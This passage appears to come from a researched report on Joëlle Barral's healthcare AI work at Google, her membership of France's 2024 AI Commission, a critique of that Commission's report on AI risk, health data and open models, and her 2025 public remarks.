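The Boston study had no comparison group of patients who saw their doctor without using AMIE first, so it could not show whether AMIE improves care. A randomised trial could show this, and Google has begun one across the United States with Included Health, a healthcare provider, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial was still under way when Google presented the video system in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

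### Women's cancers: Institut Curie and PSL University

Barral's healthcare role also includes cancer research in Paris. On the day the hub opened, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met the management of Institut Curie, a cancer hospital and research centre, to discuss working together. He announced a formal partnership a year later, during the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Google's partner is the Women's Cancers Institute, directed by the pathologist Anne Vincent-Salomon. Institut Curie founded it in 2023 with PSL University and Inserm, France's medical research institute.

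The research concerns breast and gynaecological cancers, especially triple-negative breast cancer. This type makes up about 15% of breast cancers and lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target. It often returns after treatment and spreads to other organs.

Institut Curie has digitised records from 25 years of patient care. The partners plan to use AI to analyse tissue slides, scans and molecular tests together, looking for biomarkers (measurable signs that predict which patients will respond to a treatment). The research is close to two of Barral's earlier subjects, medical imaging and digital pathology, but ActuIA, a French publication on the AI industry, does not mention her in describing it.

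Barral has a role in a related programme at PSL. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, granted the university more than $2 million for postdoctoral researchers who use AI to study women's cancers. Barral and Cédric Denis-Rémis, a vice-president of PSL, are to direct exchanges in which Google researchers share their experience and case studies with the postdoctoral researchers. ActuIA describes plans for both projects but reports no results.

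## The French AI Commission and Barral's public views on AI

Barral was still at Google Research when she took on a public role in France. In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, announced a Commission on Artificial Intelligence to help put France at the forefront of AI, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a summary by CASD, a French centre for secure data access. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, president of the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France. They submitted the Commission's report to the French president on 13 March 2024.

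### Mandate and members

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's mandate, dated 19 September 2023, was to make practical and ambitious proposals with a long-term view. The Commission had fifteen members, including its two chairs, and fifteen rapporteurs. They held 23 plenary sessions, about one a week, heard from 600 experts and interested parties, and ran an online consultation that drew almost 7,000 responses. The Commission's report, *AI* (2024), contains 25 recommendations with a total cost of about €27 billion over five years. The two largest items are €7.7 billion for a European industry in AI chips and €5.5 billion for digital public services.

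Barral was one of several commission members from the AI industry. The others included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models. Other members came from universities, public research and a trade union.

The government appointed all the Commission's members in a personal capacity, so Barral did not formally represent Google. Members gave the report their "general approval", and the Commission described it as a majority consensus. A member could therefore have opposed a particular recommendation and still approved the whole. The report lists no authors for individual chapters and no dissents, so even the chapter on healthcare, Barral's field, can't be credited to her.

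### AI risk

The Commission advised the public to be vigilant about AI's risks but not afraid. It discussed errors and bias, some of which it expected technical progress to remove, and malicious uses such as cybercrime and disinformation. Citing an experiment by RAND, an American research institute, it wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search would. Among the risks to society as a whole, it was most concerned about the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries, companies or people. These judgements concerned the models of early 2024, which were much less capable than today's.

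The Commission wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". It called an existential threat hypothetical and argued that such a threat should not dominate policy. It also asked for a national capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems so that France could spot new dangers early. In a later chapter, it accepted that machines would overtake humans in more and more areas. It expected this to happen gradually but offered little evidence for that. The bad future it described had weakened democracies, displaced workers and a few dominant companies, but no AI systems that escape human control.

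The Commission also cited the wrong document in its discussion of extinction. It described a declaration from spring 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that statement in May 2023, but the Commission's footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.

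The Commission cited an Ipsos survey in which 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. It treated this support as a sign of fear, like early fears of trains and electricity, and did not examine whether a pause would be workable or useful.

### Healthcare and health data

Doctors spend much of their time entering notes and decisions into software that is either too complicated or too limited. The Commission saw reducing this work as the most promising use of generative AI in care, because a system that can process ordinary speech could organize much of this information for them. It was more cautious about diagnosis, where AI tools set to miss nothing also raise false alarms, and the extra checks can use up the time the tools were supposed to save.

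The studies the Commission discussed included the 2024 preprint of the AMIE paper that Barral co-authored. The Commission reported AMIE's better diagnoses but warned that an online chat is far from normal medical practice. It did not disclose that the study came from Google, where one of its members worked. This was a lapse, although the Commission's account of the study was not very flattering to Google.

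The Commission also drew on a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. AI assistance improved diagnoses on average when the doctor was uncertain, but made them worse when the doctor was already confident, because some doctors changed a correct answer. The Commission concluded that AI should offer recommendations to health workers without giving the impression that it always has the best diagnosis.

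Better medical AI would need more French data, including conversations between patients and health workers, since models trained only on foreign data would reflect other languages and health systems. Access to such data is partly a legal problem. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, an organisation can usually process personal data without asking permission first. It must assess the risks itself, and the authorities can punish it if it breaks the rules. France, however, kept a system of prior authorisation for research on health data. A project that follows a standard method needs only a declaration, but any departure from the method requires authorisation, sometimes at three levels.

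The Commission recommended abolishing these authorisations. It also wanted the CNIL, France's data protection authority, to respond faster, have more resources, and consider innovation as part of its mandate. New board members would bring expertise in research and innovation.

The case for this is strongest for small research teams, which can't wait months for an answer. The main drawback is that the authorities would catch more mistakes only after the data had been used, and a fine can't undo a leak of medical records. The Commission noted that technology is making it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, which makes advance checks more valuable.

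### Open systems, competition and testing

The Commission treated openness as a matter of degree. To reuse an AI model, a developer needs its code, its weights (the parameters set by training) and a licence that allows the use. Inspecting or modifying it properly also requires information about the training data and methods. The Commission wanted public money to go to the parts of open AI development that private companies neglect, such as adapting models to rare languages. It also wanted to protect volunteer developers from liability for what a company does with their work.

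The commission judged that open models pose no significant extra risk compared with closed ones. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But it argued that restricting new models would not reduce the harm, because models with these abilities were already widely available. It added that users can get around some safeguards on closed models too.

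This argument works for abilities that open models already have, but it doesn't cover a future model with new dangerous abilities, a case the Commission did not address. Once a developer releases such a model's weights, it cannot take them back.

Its chapter on competition mentions Google repeatedly. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. The Commission worried that such companies could bundle AI with their other products, or gain control of younger AI companies by funding them, and gave Google's and Amazon's links to Anthropic as an example. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restricts large online platforms, but AI companies may not always operate as platforms, so the Commission wanted additional rules for AI. It also wanted regulators to consider a company's possible future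 market share, so that they could act before a merger made it dominant.

The Commission relied mainly on the European AI Act for testing. The Act requires developers to have high-risk systems assessed before they go on sale. The Commission also wanted independent auditors, voluntary certification and common standards. It argued that companies should not set those standards alone, because terms such as "unbiased" involve political choices. It wanted authorities that already supervise a sector, such as medical devices, to supervise the AI used in it and to share technical staff and equipment. It rejected the idea of a single French AI safety office.

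Sector authorities are well placed to check an AI system that reads X-rays, but not a general-purpose model whose most dangerous ability, for example in hacking, belongs to no sector. The shared testing capacity would have to test those models. The Commission budgeted €15 million over five years for its recommendation on evaluation, less than 0.1% of the whole plan, although it had called the ability to evaluate advanced systems essential.

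The Commission proposed a World AI Organization, in which governments would share power with researchers, companies and civil society. The organization would set binding standards, including for audits, and assess scientific knowledge about AI as the IPCC does for climate change.

### The Pause IA critique

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, said that the report ignored research on AI safety and that the Commission had no safety expert. It also called Barral's job at Google a potential conflict of interest.

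"Ignored" is too strong a word for the whole report. The Commission cited the RAND experiment and two papers, one on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and one on governing AI by controlling computing power. It also discussed red teaming, in which independent testers try to make a system misbehave, and admitted that experts did not agree on how to do it well. But Pause IA has a good case on loss of control. The chapter on whether to fear AI cites no research on the subject, and the chapter on AI that surpasses humans cites only one paper, which proposes a scale for measuring progress towards general AI.

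The complaint about expertise is also largely fair. The Commission grouped its members' and rapporteurs' expertise under five headings: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. Safety was not among them. Some members had technical knowledge relevant to safety, but that is different from having worked on how advanced systems might fail.

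Pause IA was right that Barral had a potential conflict of interest, because she worked for a company that the Commission's proposals could affect. Her appointment in a personal capacity did not change who employed her. A potential conflict of interest depends on a person's position and does not require misconduct. The same reasoning applies to LeCun and Mensch.

The Commission said it had worked independently of the government and parliament, but did not say the same about companies. Its chapter on method does not mention declarations of interest or rules on when a member should withdraw from a discussion, either of which would have helped to answer the charge.

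Whether the conflict influenced the report is a separate question. Pause IA cited no statement or act of Barral's, so the only available test is whether the recommendations favoured Google. They point in different directions:

| Proposal | Possible effect on Google |
|---|---|
| End prior authorisation for research on health data | Faster access to French data for its medical research |
| Expand private computing centres, with a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France | More customers for Google Cloud |
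| Strengthen competition rules for AI | Closer scrutiny of its cloud business, bundling and investments |
| Support open AI systems | More competition for its closed models, but more users for its open ones |
| Require independent testing | Higher costs, though smaller rivals might find them harder to bear |

The health data proposal is the closest to Barral's work. When the Commission finished its report, Google was already discussing a partnership with Institut Curie that might involve work on the institute's patient records. But public laboratories and start-ups would benefit too, and the Commission argued that restrictions tend to protect established companies, which can collect their own data and afford to comply.

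The computing proposals might have benefited Google more. The Commission suggested that France secure at least 30,000 advanced AI chips from private suppliers in 2024, and did not exclude suppliers from outside Europe. It said that hosting one or two centres for a "digital giant" could easily double that number, and that France might open talks with such a company. It did not name Google, and Amazon or Microsoft would have been equally eligible.

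It is harder to tell whether the Commission's support for open systems served Google's interests. The Commission wrote that Google no longer published its models openly, whereas Meta and Mistral published some of theirs. By that account, the policy suited LeCun's and Mensch's employers better than Barral's. But on 21 February 2024, three weeks before the Commission submitted its report, Google released Gemma, a family of open-weight models that others can download and adapt. By then Google also had something to gain from a policy that favoured open models.

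The competition chapter is the strongest evidence against the idea that Google shaped the report. It presents Google as an example of excessive market power, which a company that controlled the text would be unlikely to allow. Google could still have had a smaller influence on particular passages, and only the Commission's internal drafts or minutes could settle that.

### Barral's statements in 2025

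Barral gave her own views on AI in healthcare in *From Patients To Experts*, a panel discussion with Stanislas Niox-Chateau, the chief executive of Doctolib, which many French patients use to book medical appointments. Benoît Georges of the newspaper *Les Echos* moderated. The recording is undated, but the discussion probably took place in June 2025, since Barral called Google's medical model MedGemma a recent release and said a hackathon in Paris would follow in early July.

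Georges asked what medicine would look like in five to ten years. Barral chose ten, because medical training takes about that long in most countries and today's students will begin their careers then. She expected generative AI to help everyone who works in healthcare, including nurses, specialists and family doctors. For example, she said an oncologist could have the combined expertise of all the oncologists in the world.

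That picture is optimistic, because a system may contain the knowledge of many experts without conveying it to the person using it. Google's own test of clinicians using AMIE and the radiology experiment cited by the Commission both point to this problem, which Barral did not discuss on the panel.

Barral's fellow panellist Niox-Chateau put more emphasis on saving time. He wanted AI to take over administrative work, which he thought could free 20–30% of a health worker's day, and he called for more training places. Barral said Google was exploring a possible collaboration with his company, Doctolib.

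Georges then asked how Google would stop AI-generated search answers from inventing facts or misunderstanding patients. Barral replied that Google was "not here to provide a diagnosis". If someone asks which medication to take, she said, the search engine should direct them to a doctor when appropriate and, in France, help them find an appointment quickly. She added that the right advice depends on the country, because doctors in different places may treat the same symptoms differently.

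Her other safeguard was to show sources. Google's AI search features summarise several web pages and link to them, and Barral said that people with health questions particularly want to know where the information comes from. She added that they are willing to wait longer for a more carefully reasoned answer.

These measures reduce the harm from a bad answer, but they don't show how often one occurs. A link helps only if the reader follows it and can judge the page. Information and diagnosis are also hard to separate in practice, since a summary of the common causes of someone's symptoms may look very much like a diagnosis to that person. Barral distinguished more clearly between search and AMIE, which does suggest diagnoses. She described AMIE as research, unconnected to any product.

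She called Google's approach to healthcare "bold and responsible", a phrase the company often uses about AI. On the panel, she described the responsible part as careful evaluation, reliable information and work with partners such as Institut Curie. She gave no example of a result that would make Google delay or abandon a medical system, so the phrase is better evidence of her general attitude than of any particular rule.

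Barral was more specific about countries with too few doctors. She said that Google's screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had reached 700,000 people, especially in India and Thailand, and that the company planned to reach six million over the next ten years. She also wanted open-weight models to be widely used, so that local developers could adapt them to a particular region or disease. This is a good practical argument for releasing medical models, because Google can't build a separate system for every region and disease. Someone still has to test each adapted version on local patients, and a region that lacks doctors may also lack the people to do that.

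Her support for open-weight models resembles the Commission's position, but she expressed it more than a year later and about medicine. It therefore does not show that she wrote or even argued for the Commission's chapter on open systems.

The other appearance was an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which Google DeepMind released as a podcast on 7 May 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AI and the Future of Health with Joelle Barral* (2025), they discussed AI that analyses medical images, models that combine several kinds of data, and the future of medical professions. In the description, the company also hopes that AI will expand access to care and "bring back the joy of practicing medicine". This is close to what Barral said on the panel about helping health workers, but the wording is Google DeepMind's and may not be hers.

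Barral did not discuss AI regulation, loss of control or human extinction on the panel, and Google DeepMind's description of the podcast does not mention them. Both conversations were about healthcare, so these omissions are not evidence of her views on those subjects. The Commission's statements on extinction do not establish her own views either.
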